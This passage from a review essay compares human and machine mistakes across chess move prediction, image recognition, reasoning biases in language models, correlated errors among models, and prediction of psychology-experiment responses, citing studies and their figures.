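The sampling program perfectly reproduces how the population plays, yet it matches only 44.5% of moves. Both programs have learned the same thing, so the blunders are missing because of the rule for choosing a move.

Training does not push a model towards the most common move either. Otter is trained to maximise log-likelihood, which is highest on average when the model's probabilities match the real ones. In the example, the correct probabilities give an average loss of 0.94 nats, while a model that underestimated the blunders and gave the three moves 85%, 10% and 5% would average 1.12. Blunders count for less in training than common moves, but only in proportion to how often they happen, which is the weighting the model needs to learn their true frequency.

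The example assumes perfect learning. A real network may still misjudge how often people blunder, especially if it lacks information about something that affects blunders. Dziwniel and Lu tested this by sampling moves from two versions of a network, one with clock information and one without. In positions where players had less than 5% of their starting time left, people blundered 11.6% of the time, the version with clock information 11.4%, and the version without it 9.5%. When they gave the first version false clock data showing that the player had plenty of time, its blunder rate in the same positions fell to 9.0%.

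Sampling therefore reproduced about four-fifths of the blunders even without the clock, and adding the clock accounted for nearly all the rest. The version without the clock had learned an average of calm and hurried play, so it was slightly too weak when players had plenty of time and too strong when they had almost none. These results come from one full training run of each version. They also compare only the rate of blunders, so the model could still blunder in different positions from people.

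McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, the network was right 71.7% of the time when given the position and details such as the players' ratings and remaining time, so human blunders are partly predictable. The researchers' move-prediction models did far worse at the same task.

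Move-matching accuracy can thus rank a program that never blunders above one that blunders exactly as people do. Log-likelihood does not have this problem. Tang and colleagues also report perplexity, a version of log-likelihood on which lower is better, and Maia-2 scored 4.07 while the best Maia model scored 4.67. Maia-2's advantage in the probability given to the human move was larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves, which is better evidence of progress on human mistakes than the gain in accuracy.

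### Sampling in real games

If a program always plays the move it thinks people are most likely to choose, it avoids blunders that tempt only a minority of players, so it can be stronger than the people it learned from. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues compared this method with sampling in thousands of games on Lichess. Against opponents rated around 1100, a version of Allie that sampled its moves played at a level of 1134, while a version that always chose the most likely move played at 1799. But the second version was also set to imitate a 2500-rated player, so the method of choosing moves cannot explain the whole difference.

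Against opponents rated around 2500, the sampling version of Allie played at only 2136 and made blunders that such strong players would avoid. Experts calculate ahead in difficult positions, but a network that picks a move without searching does not. Another version therefore added a tree search that ran longer in positions where the model predicted that a person would think longer. This version played at 2528 against the same level of opponent and matched expert moves slightly more often. Although search made Maia less human-like, some search seems necessary to imitate players who calculate ahead.

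Many of Allie's opponents said it played like a person, although some complained about its late-game blunders. They all knew they were playing a program, so their comments cannot replace a Turing test. Dziwniel and Lu have not tested their model against human opponents.

### Predicting individual players

All these programs predict a typical player of a given rating. Suppose that in some position, half the players in a rating band would castle and half would advance a pawn. A model of the band can match only half their moves. But if Anna always castles in such positions, a model that has learned from her games could match her every time. Variation that looks random within a group may come from consistent differences between its members, so a model of individuals has a higher noise ceiling.

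Monroe and colleagues summarise several attempts to build such models. In 2021, McIlroy-Young and others showed that a program could reliably identify a player from a few games. This shows that individual style is stable enough to learn, although identifying a player does not require predicting their moves. The following year they trained an existing model further on one person's games and predicted that person's moves more accurately. In 2025, Tang and others introduced Maia4All, which needs far fewer games because it starts from models of prototype players and adjusts them to the new player. Dziwniel and Lu mention a 2026 extension of Maia-3 that adds a representation of each player's style.

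Chess is an easy place to model individual people because many players have left long records of their decisions. But a model can get better at predicting a player's moves without capturing that player's particular mistakes. Most moves are not blunders, so the model could improve its score a good deal just by learning which openings the player prefers.

### Why it took 23 years

The length of the delay between Deep Blue and Maia depends partly on how the milestones are defined. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg say that machines had definitively surpassed people by 2005, which would shorten the delay to 15 years. Good imitation began in 2020 but was still incomplete. Either way, machines were winning at chess long before any program could reproduce amateur play at a chosen level, so the claim about order holds here.

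A lack of data explains much of the wait. Maia's nine models were trained on 108 million games, about as many as Lichess users were playing every three and a half months by 2020. The Lichess games that Tang and colleagues used for training go back only to 2013. Deep Blue's programmers did not need that much data, because they could write rules for judging positions and rely on an enormous search. Nobody could have written similar rules to predict which pawn a 1300-rated player will wrongly take, so imitation may have been harder than winning with the tools of 1997.

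Once the data and AlphaZero's methods existed, progress was quick. Maia appeared about three years after AlphaZero, used a smaller network of the same kind, and predicted human moves better than any engine the researchers tested. GPT-3.5 later did better than Maia on the blitz games, as a by-product of learning to predict text. These early successes suggest that neglect was also part of the reason human-like programs came late. Chess websites wanted opponents that amateurs could enjoy, but they kept limiting the search of strong engines, and apparently no one had measured whether this made the engines play like people.

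The slow progress since then shows the difficulty more clearly. On the same blitz games, accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 51.6% with Maia to 57.1% with Maia-3, a gain of 5.5 points in almost six years of deliberate work. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that doubling the size of their model, Allie, barely helped, and concluded that the supply of human games was the main limit. But the smallest version of Maia-3 came within half a point of Allie with about one-seventieth of its parameters, so better designs were still available. The noise ceiling may also explain some of the slow progress.

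## Mistakes in recognising images

Image recognition is well suited to comparing human and machine mistakes, because each picture has a right answer and researchers can show the same pictures to both. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that a program must sort into 1,000 categories. AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, unexpectedly won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Networks of this kind detect small patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones. Within a few years, one had surpassed people on the test, according to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021).

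### A cat with an elephant's skin

When the grey, wrinkled skin of an elephant fills the outline of a cat, people call the picture a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled such a picture an Indian elephant with 64% probability, and its next two most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures like this one, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then picked one of 16 categories, such as cat, elephant or clock. The instructions told them there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers counted only the answers that named one of the two objects:

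shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape preference was 96%. ResNet-50's was 22%, and three other networks scored between 17% and 43%.

The networks probably learned to rely on texture because texture is often enough to classify ImageNet's photographs. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's outline, had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. An unrestricted ResNet-50 did so for 93%.

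The researchers gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture was no longer a useful clue, and trained ResNet-50 on the results. The model's shape preference rose to 81%, although its design had not changed. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76% to 60%, but a version trained on both kinds of image, and then again on ordinary ones, reached 77%.

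These percentages leave out answers that named neither object, and many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that some of the textures contain outlines of the object they came from, so an answer counted as texture may partly reflect shape. But none of these problems seems large enough to explain a gap between 96% and 22%.

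### Missing the same pictures

How often people and machines misidentify the same pictures has to be measured separately from the preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues did this in the 2020 paper that introduced error consistency, or kappa, where 0 means chance agreement. They compared people with 16 standard networks on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, line drawings and silhouettes. They also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, which at the time led a benchmark for predicting brain recordings. The table shows results for the pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

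| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made much the same mistakes as ResNet-50, and its mistakes were no more like people's. AlexNet, by then eight years old, matched people's mistakes slightly better than either. Networks agreed with one another more than people did on all three kinds of picture. Two networks of different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121, had a kappa of 0.79 with each other.

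In their 2021 paper, Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks agree so closely because they learn the same shortcuts from the same images. As evidence, they found that very different networks trained on the same images agreed more than identical networks trained on different images.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not make mistakes more like people's on line drawings or pictures with conflicting cues. Their mistakes were more like people's on silhouettes and less like them on ordinary photographs. The result for photographs is weak because only two people took part, and the people and the networks were each right about 96% of the time, leaving few mistakes to compare.

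### What more training data changed

The 2021 study compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches and blurred, noisy or rotated photographs. Some models had learned from about a million images and others from up to a billion. The best models were more accurate than people overall, but people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time.

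On five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting cues), people were still more accurate than the models, and more accurate models made mistakes that were more like people's. On the other 12 sets, where models were more accurate than people, greater accuracy did not make their mistakes more human-like. This difference may be partly arithmetic, because the highest kappa a model can reach rises as its accuracy approaches human accuracy and falls again as it exceeds it.

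The amount of training data cannot explain all the differences between models. Noisy Student learned from 300 million images and was far more accurate than people, but its error consistency with them was poor. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million images paired with text, came much closer to people. The researchers trained one version of ResNet-50 on labels produced by CLIP and another with CLIP's method of matching images to text. Neither version matched CLIP's performance on altered images, and the researchers concluded that this performance came from the combination of CLIP's design and training method.

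Several of the newer models also relied more on shape than standard networks did, though none matched people. Adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to fool the network, increased this reliance on shape, and stronger training increased it further. Yet turning a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%, so relying on shape was not enough to make recognition robust.

Training with language may also make networks rely more on shape and less on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports this shift in networks' answers, although the experiment used a small image dataset.

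### Looking at different parts of the picture

A network can give the same answer as a person while relying on a different part of the picture. Researchers built an online game, ClickMe, to find out which parts people use. Players teach a virtual student to recognise an object by highlighting the parts that identify it. For a network, the researchers calculate how much a small change to each pixel would affect its decision. The correlation between the two resulting maps of the picture measures how far people and the network rely on the same places.

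In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with people on where the important features were and how the networks used them. They found that more accurate networks were less like people. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), this trade-off appeared in all three datasets they used, including ClickMe.

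*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that networks' maps became more human-like as accuracy improved, until the best of them captured about half the variation in people's maps. The match then dropped sharply in more accurate networks, which had begun to use features such as background textures and labels in the image. In one example, a network relied on a watermark.

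The same researchers found a similar reversal when they compared networks with the brain. They fitted a formula that uses a network's internal activity to predict the firing of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, and tested it on new images. Predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and have worsened since. At that peak, the best explained roughly half the variation in firing. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) had already reported such a decline. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on a version of ImageNet, predicted the neurons' firing no better than a small network from 2019.

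These trends describe the best match available at each level of accuracy, so they do not mean that every accurate network is a poor model of vision. They also concern image features and neurons, not mistakes. Linsley and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks' errors became more human-like as accuracy rose. Both findings can be true, because a person and a network may both fail to recognise an object when the picture shows too little of it, even if they normally rely on different features.

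### The harmonising method

Fel and colleagues tried to remove the trade-off with a training method called the neural harmonizer. Ordinary training adjusts a network to name objects correctly. The harmonizer also trains the network to make its map of important pixels match the map that people produced for the same picture. A network that recognises a fish by the watermark on the photograph can name the fish correctly, but its map will match the human one poorly.

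The method made networks more accurate and their maps more human-like. The better match is unsurprising, since the networks had trained on people's maps. Linsley and colleagues report two other results that are stronger evidence, because the method had not trained the networks to produce them. Harmonised networks responded in a more human-like way to images altered to fool them, and they were significantly better at predicting the monkey neurons.

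The trade-off appeared when developers trained networks only to be accurate, and it shrank when they also trained them to use the features people use, so it is avoidable. This supports the explanation that imitation lags because developers have neglected it, although the remedy took a lot of work, because people had to mark up a large share of ImageNet.

### Judging single answers about pictures

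Zhang and colleagues included three vision tasks in their Turing-like tests: identifying the objects in a picture, estimating colours, and predicting where people look. Judges saw one answer at a time and said whether it came from a person or a machine. Across the vision and language tasks, human judges often mistook machines for people, while simple classifiers were much better at telling them apart. As with short conversations, judges cannot tell from one believable answer which pictures a system finds hard.

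### Models since 2025

*LAION-C* (2025) used a new set of altered pictures to test models trained on huge collections of web images. Kappa between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, which the paper takes as a sign that large differences remain. But the experiment collected only one person's answer for each picture, so it could not measure how well two people agree. Pairs of people scored only 0.33 on the 2020 pictures with conflicting cues, so 0.45 may not be low.

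Xu and colleagues reused the human data from the 2021 study and grouped the images by how far each alteration had lowered people's accuracy. They excluded the worst alterations, where people were only guessing. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, were the most consistently human-like. Vision transformers, which are newer and often more accurate than convolutional networks, made the least human-like mistakes on mildly altered images. On severely altered images, their mistakes were more human-like than those of convolutional networks, whose kappa came close to zero under blur and noise.

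When pictures were mildly altered, several models were also close to people in the wrong categories they chose, even though they did not miss the same pictures as often as people did. An altered picture can suggest a particular wrong object, which seems to mislead both people and models.

Vision-language models resemble people in another test, in which a colour word is printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that eight models overwhelmingly favoured the word over the ink. The word distracts people too, but when asked for the ink colour they are usually slow rather than wrong. The models are therefore biased in the same direction as people, but probably not to the same degree.

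In the most recent study of shared mistakes, *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes from the 2018 study and compared them with the ten people who had seen the same images. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.489. Only four of the 34 models that were more accurate than people reached that level. The table shows some of the results.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
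|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.1% | 0.478 |
| GPT-5 | 78.5% | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |

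SigLIP and CLIP both learned from images paired with text, but SigLIP was more accurate and less human-like. Unequal accuracy does not explain SigLIP's low kappa, because two respondents with accuracies of 84% and 72% can reach a kappa of 0.66 if the less accurate one is wrong on every image the other gets wrong.

CLIP's result complicates the claim that AI systems outperform people before they can imitate them. The 2021 model was about as accurate as people on these silhouettes and came close to their level of agreement. Athreya and Malladi gave it some help by using other silhouettes to fit a simple classifier to the older networks. Even so, machines seem to have become accurate and fairly human-like on this kind of image at almost the same time. Progress since then has been uneven. Only nine of the 23 commercial models in the test had a higher kappa than CLIP, although all 23 are years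 newer.

The best recent models are therefore closer to people than earlier ones, but a newer model is not always closer than its predecessor. Kappa rose between the older and newer OpenAI and Google models in the table. Among Anthropic's models, it rose to 0.589 with Claude Opus 4.6, then fell to 0.329 with the next version. The test used only 80 silhouettes, so some of these differences may be due to chance. One of the ten participants agreed with the other nine at 0.616, so Opus 4.6's score of 0.589 does not mean that it is more human than people.

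The same model, Opus 4.6, did much worse at matching people when choosing the odd one out of three objects. It made the most common human choice in 40% of 500 cases, barely more than the 39% it would have scored by always naming the same position. GPT-5.5 did best, with 56%, but the maximum achievable score was about 86%, based on how consistently people repeated the choice.

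## Human reasoning errors in language models

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but many people answer at once that the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. The puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer for people who don't stop to check.

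Language models made the same mistake as people on these puzzles before they learned to avoid it, whereas chess programs beat people long before they could imitate amateurs.

### From nonsense to the human mistake

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 on 150 puzzles. Fifty had the same structure as the bat-and-ball problem. Another fifty resembled a puzzle in which 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes, not 100 minutes. The rest involved doubling. If a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, the cave is half full after 59 days, but the tempting answer is 30. About 450 people each answered a few of the same questions.

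| Respondent | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (curie) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The earliest models mostly wrote nonsense, such as GPT-1's answer of "a lot" to the question about the cave. Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, got some puzzles right, but nearly all of them were widget puzzles, where repeating the most frequent number in the question often gives the correct answer. Davinci-003 was the first model in the table to give the intuitive but wrong answer most of the time, and it did so more often than people.

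Davinci-003 made much the same kinds of mistakes as people. The tempting answer made up 84% of its mistakes and 89% of people's, but only 37% of those made by ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. Human-like mistakes therefore came before competence, which counts against the claim that machines always outperform people before they can imitate them. But no model in the table matched people's mix of right and wrong answers. Accuracy jumped from 5% for davinci-003 to 59% for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, compared with 38% for people.

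The researchers found a similar pattern with semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a false assumption. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer two, although Noah built the Ark. Davinci-003 fell for 72% of these illusions and people for 64%. The researchers counted a model as fooled only if it gave the right fact when asked about it separately, so ignorance cannot explain the result. ChatGPT spotted the false assumption in 74% of the questions with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4, while people spotted it in 26%.

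### Famous puzzles and new ones

The bat-and-ball problem appears all over the internet, usually with its solution, so a model could answer it correctly from memory. Earlier researchers had copied the three original questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test word for word. Hagendorff and colleagues used new questions, such as one about a potato and a camera that cost $1.40 together, to prevent models from recalling a published answer.

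A model can still learn a formula from examples and apply it to puzzles with new objects and numbers. When the researchers showed davinci-003 two solved widget puzzles, its accuracy on others of that type rose from 2% to 92%. Seven examples raised its accuracy on doubling puzzles from 12% to 92%, and 30 examples raised its accuracy on puzzles like the bat and the ball from 0% to about 78%. ChatGPT's training may have included enough similar puzzles to have the same effect, so its success on these puzzles is weak evidence of better reasoning in general. Its success on the semantic illusions is harder to explain this way, because they cover many subjects and have no common formula.

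### Believable conclusions

Suppose all students read, and some readers write essays. Many people accept the conclusion that some students write essays. If the second premise is instead that some readers are professors, fewer people accept the conclusion that some students are professors. Neither conclusion follows, because the readers in the second premise may all be non-students. Psychologists call this difference a content effect. People reason better when the logically correct answer fits their beliefs about the world.

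In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote new problems to test for such effects in people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. On arguments like the one about students, people and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Their main error was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Problems that people often got wrong also tended to be hard for the models, even among problems of the same type.

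The match was looser on the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right choice is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3, the two cards the rule mentions. People do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

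Lampinen and colleagues had everyone pick exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Human participants did no better than chance overall, although the slowest 15% beat it on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people, but they also gained more from realistic rules, which makes them more biased on this measure.

The models' wrong choices were less like people's. The models picked the two cards named in the rule less often than people did, and more often picked a card like the F, which cannot test the rule whatever is on its back. This difference depended partly on how the researchers converted the models' probabilities into choices. With a simpler method, some of the errors looked more like people's.

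### Copied biases and shared causes

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model may acquire a content effect by copying the faulty inferences people make in the text it learns from. Alternatively, people and models may develop the same bias independently, because most statements they encounter are both believable and true, which makes relying on belief a useful shortcut. *CogBias* (2026) describes a dispute among psychologists over whether such biases are failures of reasoning or sensible habits that fail outside the conditions they suit.

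Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by removing every faulty argument from a model's training text but leaving the ordinary true statements. A copied bias should then disappear, while one that arose independently should remain. Lampinen and colleagues proposed such experiments but did not run any.

Hagendorff and colleagues' results offer indirect evidence that people and language models make the bat-and-ball mistake for the same reason. They argue that the early models answered without intermediate steps, much like a person who says the first thing that comes to mind. When they told davinci-003 to use algebra, its rate of tempting answers fell from 80% to 29%. When they told GPT-4 to give only a short answer, which took away its chance to work through the problem, its rate rose from 0% to 10%, and the tempting answer again accounted for most of its mistakes.

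Copying human writing could produce the same results. Text that sets out the algebra usually ends with the right answer, so an instruction to use algebra may lead the model to imitate more careful writers. GPT-4 also solved 88% of the puzzles without written working, so the lack of it is not enough to cause the mistake. Copying is the more likely explanation for errors that people make because they can hold only a few things in mind, since a model has access to everything in its prompt.

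### Bias tests on reasoning models

If people's biases come from answering too fast, the step-by-step working of reasoning models should reduce them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested the idea on seven models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 30 short business scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias, and the model answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The bias score was

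score = (average answer to biased version − average answer to neutral version) / (number of options − 1)

with the sign set so that a positive score is a shift in the direction expected of people. On an 11-point scale, for example, a shift from 5 to 6.6 in that direction would score 0.16.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | Result in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Let an irrelevant number pull their estimate towards it | +0.16 | Same direction as people |
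| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or losses | −0.34 | Reversed |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.59 | Leaned the opposite way, but varied widely by scenario |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already think | −0.14 | Leaned the opposite way |
| Escalation of commitment | Keep investing in a failing project | −0.07 | Leaned the opposite way |
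| Availability | Overrate the likelihood of things that come easily to mind | −0.04 | No clear effect |

Anchoring was the only bias that all seven models shared with people. Framing also changed the models' answers, but in the opposite direction from people's. Neither copying human text nor sharing the cause of the human bias explains this reversal, because either would bias the models in the same direction as people. Kraishan suspects that post-training overcorrected the framing bias, though the experiment did not test this.

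Each bias was tested with only five scenarios, so only the results for anchoring and framing are reliable. The large score for loss aversion may not reflect a bias, because, as Kraishan notes, a model could get it by choosing whichever option pays the most on average. In that case, the two versions of those scenarios differ in a way that should affect the choice, and changing the answer is not a mistake.

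Longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring. Reasoning models were slightly more biased than similar models without reasoning, but the difference could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as biased when it wrote several hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of working as when it wrote none. On the bat-and-ball problem, by contrast, written working helped davinci-003 a great deal. The reason may be that adding up the prices shows that 10 cents is wrong, whereas there is no such check for an estimate pulled towards an irrelevant number. Telling the models to restate every number in the question lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but by less than a tenth on average, and this too could be due to chance.

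Results from other tests differ on which biases remain. Kraishan cites a 2025 study by Knipper and others in which models behaved as the human bias predicts in 18% to 57% of cases. Two reasoning models resisted framing better than the rest but showed no comparable gain on other biases. Itzhak and others found that some biases appeared only after post-training. But Binz and colleagues found that reasoning was among the areas where post-training reduced human-likeness most, possibly because it overwrites habits that base models had learned from people.

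Kraishan did not test people on the scenarios, so the anchoring score cannot show whether models are more or less biased than people. That comparison requires human results on the same task. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) adapted two experiments on people's distrust of algorithms and ran them on eight models in 2024. In one, the models were asked how far they would trust a human expert or an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. Five of the models favoured the expert on all 27, while people in the original experiment had favoured the expert on 77% of tasks.

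The models then saw ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half the trials. The models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, including about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance. People tend to avoid an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. The models had exaggerated this bias when asked for an opinion, but they showed the opposite bias when they had to bet.

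Language models may also be more biased than people in their moral judgements. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises research in which language models amplified human biases in moral decisions.

### Errors people do not make

Some language model errors have little to do with a question's content. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the strongest pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the preference stayed with the letter, not the answer. Most of the effect came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so the finding is weak evidence about stronger models.

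A wrong answer alone is poor evidence that a model has reproduced a human misconception. A model biased toward answering C will sometimes choose the same wrong option as most students only because that option is labeled C. Rotating the options, as Ali did, distinguishes this bias from a shared misconception.

Stronger models make fewer errors of this kind, but the remaining errors are not necessarily ones people make. The models that chose the wrong cards in the Wason task or showed the reversed framing effect could follow the question, and their answers looked sensible but were wrong in ways people seldom are.

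### Different models, same mistakes

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 exam-style questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, versus 33% for random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, versus 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, as did accurate models from different companies.

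Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with CAPA, an extension of error consistency that counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are identical. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option. For models that put all their probability on one answer, the observed agreement is the share of questions on which both give the same answer. With four options, the agreement expected by chance is

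expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) / 3

because two models that are both wrong have a one in three chance of picking the same wrong option. The rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa.

Suppose two models each score 80% on 100 questions. Both are right on 72 and both are wrong on 12, and they give the same wrong answer on 8 of those 12. Error consistency counts the 84 questions where both are right or both are wrong as agreements, which gives a score of 0.50. CAPA counts only the 80 where they give the same answer, against 65.3 expected by chance, which gives 0.42.

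Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This is a trend across capability levels, so it does not by itself show that models have become more alike over time.

More recent models fit the pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors. For five smaller models, the correlation was 0.20. The correlation between the strong models' errors and the smaller models' errors was only 0.07, so the strong models were not just failing on questions that are hard for every model.

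These shared mistakes make a majority vote among models less useful. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n judges with an average error correlation of r:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For the three strong models, this is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the practical effect. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with about 91% for the best single model.

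Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the true answer will appear to make the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in estimation questions and found the key suspect for only 5.5% of them, too few to explain why the models erred in the same direction. But those were small models that made many errors. For a model that is right 92% of the time, a few faulty keys could account for a large share of its apparent mistakes.

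Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues compared the models' wrong answers with people's, so the models could be converging on human misconceptions or on mistakes of their own. Tempting wrong options probably explain some of the agreement, since Liu and colleagues found that models chose the wrong answer students picked most often at a rate above chance.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes a rough comparison between language models and people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. But the people had answered different questions, and forecasting errors can be correlated without any shared misconception. For example, if two forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated, because both forecasts would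 be too low when an event happened and too high when it didn't. A fairer test would give the same questions to people and several models, then compare how often a model's wrong answers match another model's with how often they match a person's.

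## Predicting what people do in psychology experiments

Trick questions test only a small part of human behaviour. Psychologists have also recorded millions of decisions people make as they learn from rewards, recognise words, take risks and share money with strangers. In their 2026 paper on post-training, Binz and colleagues used such records to score language models on hundreds of experiments, using the same method for each.

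### The Psych-201 dataset

The researchers put out a call for data on social media. Each contribution presents an experimental session as text, with the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. The resulting dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. In others, they judge whether an email is a phishing attempt, interpret words such as "some", or decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Several studies include children or compare people across countries.

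A model's score is its average loss on the responses of participants whom the researchers set aside for testing. The model predicts each response from the transcript so far, including the participant's earlier responses, so it can adapt to that person as the session goes on.

Binz and colleagues tested three families of models: Qwen from Alibaba, Llama from Meta and Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI. They compared each post-trained model with its base model using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much the individual values vary:

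d = (average loss of post-trained model − average loss of base model) / standard deviation of the losses

They calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results. A positive value means post-training made the model worse at predicting people. The average was 0.11 for instruction tuning (which teaches a model to follow requests), 0.14 for reasoning training, and 0.07 for training that adds image processing. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The best model overall was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, with an average loss of 1.557 nats. It comes from an older generation, but the latest Qwen generations have no base models of that size.

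These effects are consistent, but all three averages fall below a d of 0.2, which psychologists conventionally treat as small. The study covers only models with published parameters, so it includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Developers of those models may post-train them differently, which could change the size of the effect.

### Overconfidence and format

Post-training might simply make models overconfident, like the one that predicted a 99% chance of a person taking a gamble that only 70% of people took. Such a model scores badly but still ranks the responses correctly, so researchers could correct its predictions by making the probabilities less extreme.

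If overconfidence were the whole explanation, a base model and its post-trained version would be equally good at naming the most likely response. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that post-trained models were consistently less accurate than their base models. Post-training must therefore also have changed which response the models ranked first. The check does not measure how much overconfidence contributes.

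The lack of a chat format does not explain the assistants' poor scores. The transcripts don't look like the conversations that assistants are trained to have, so the researchers also presented them in each model's usual chat format. This made the predictions worse, especially for Qwen3.

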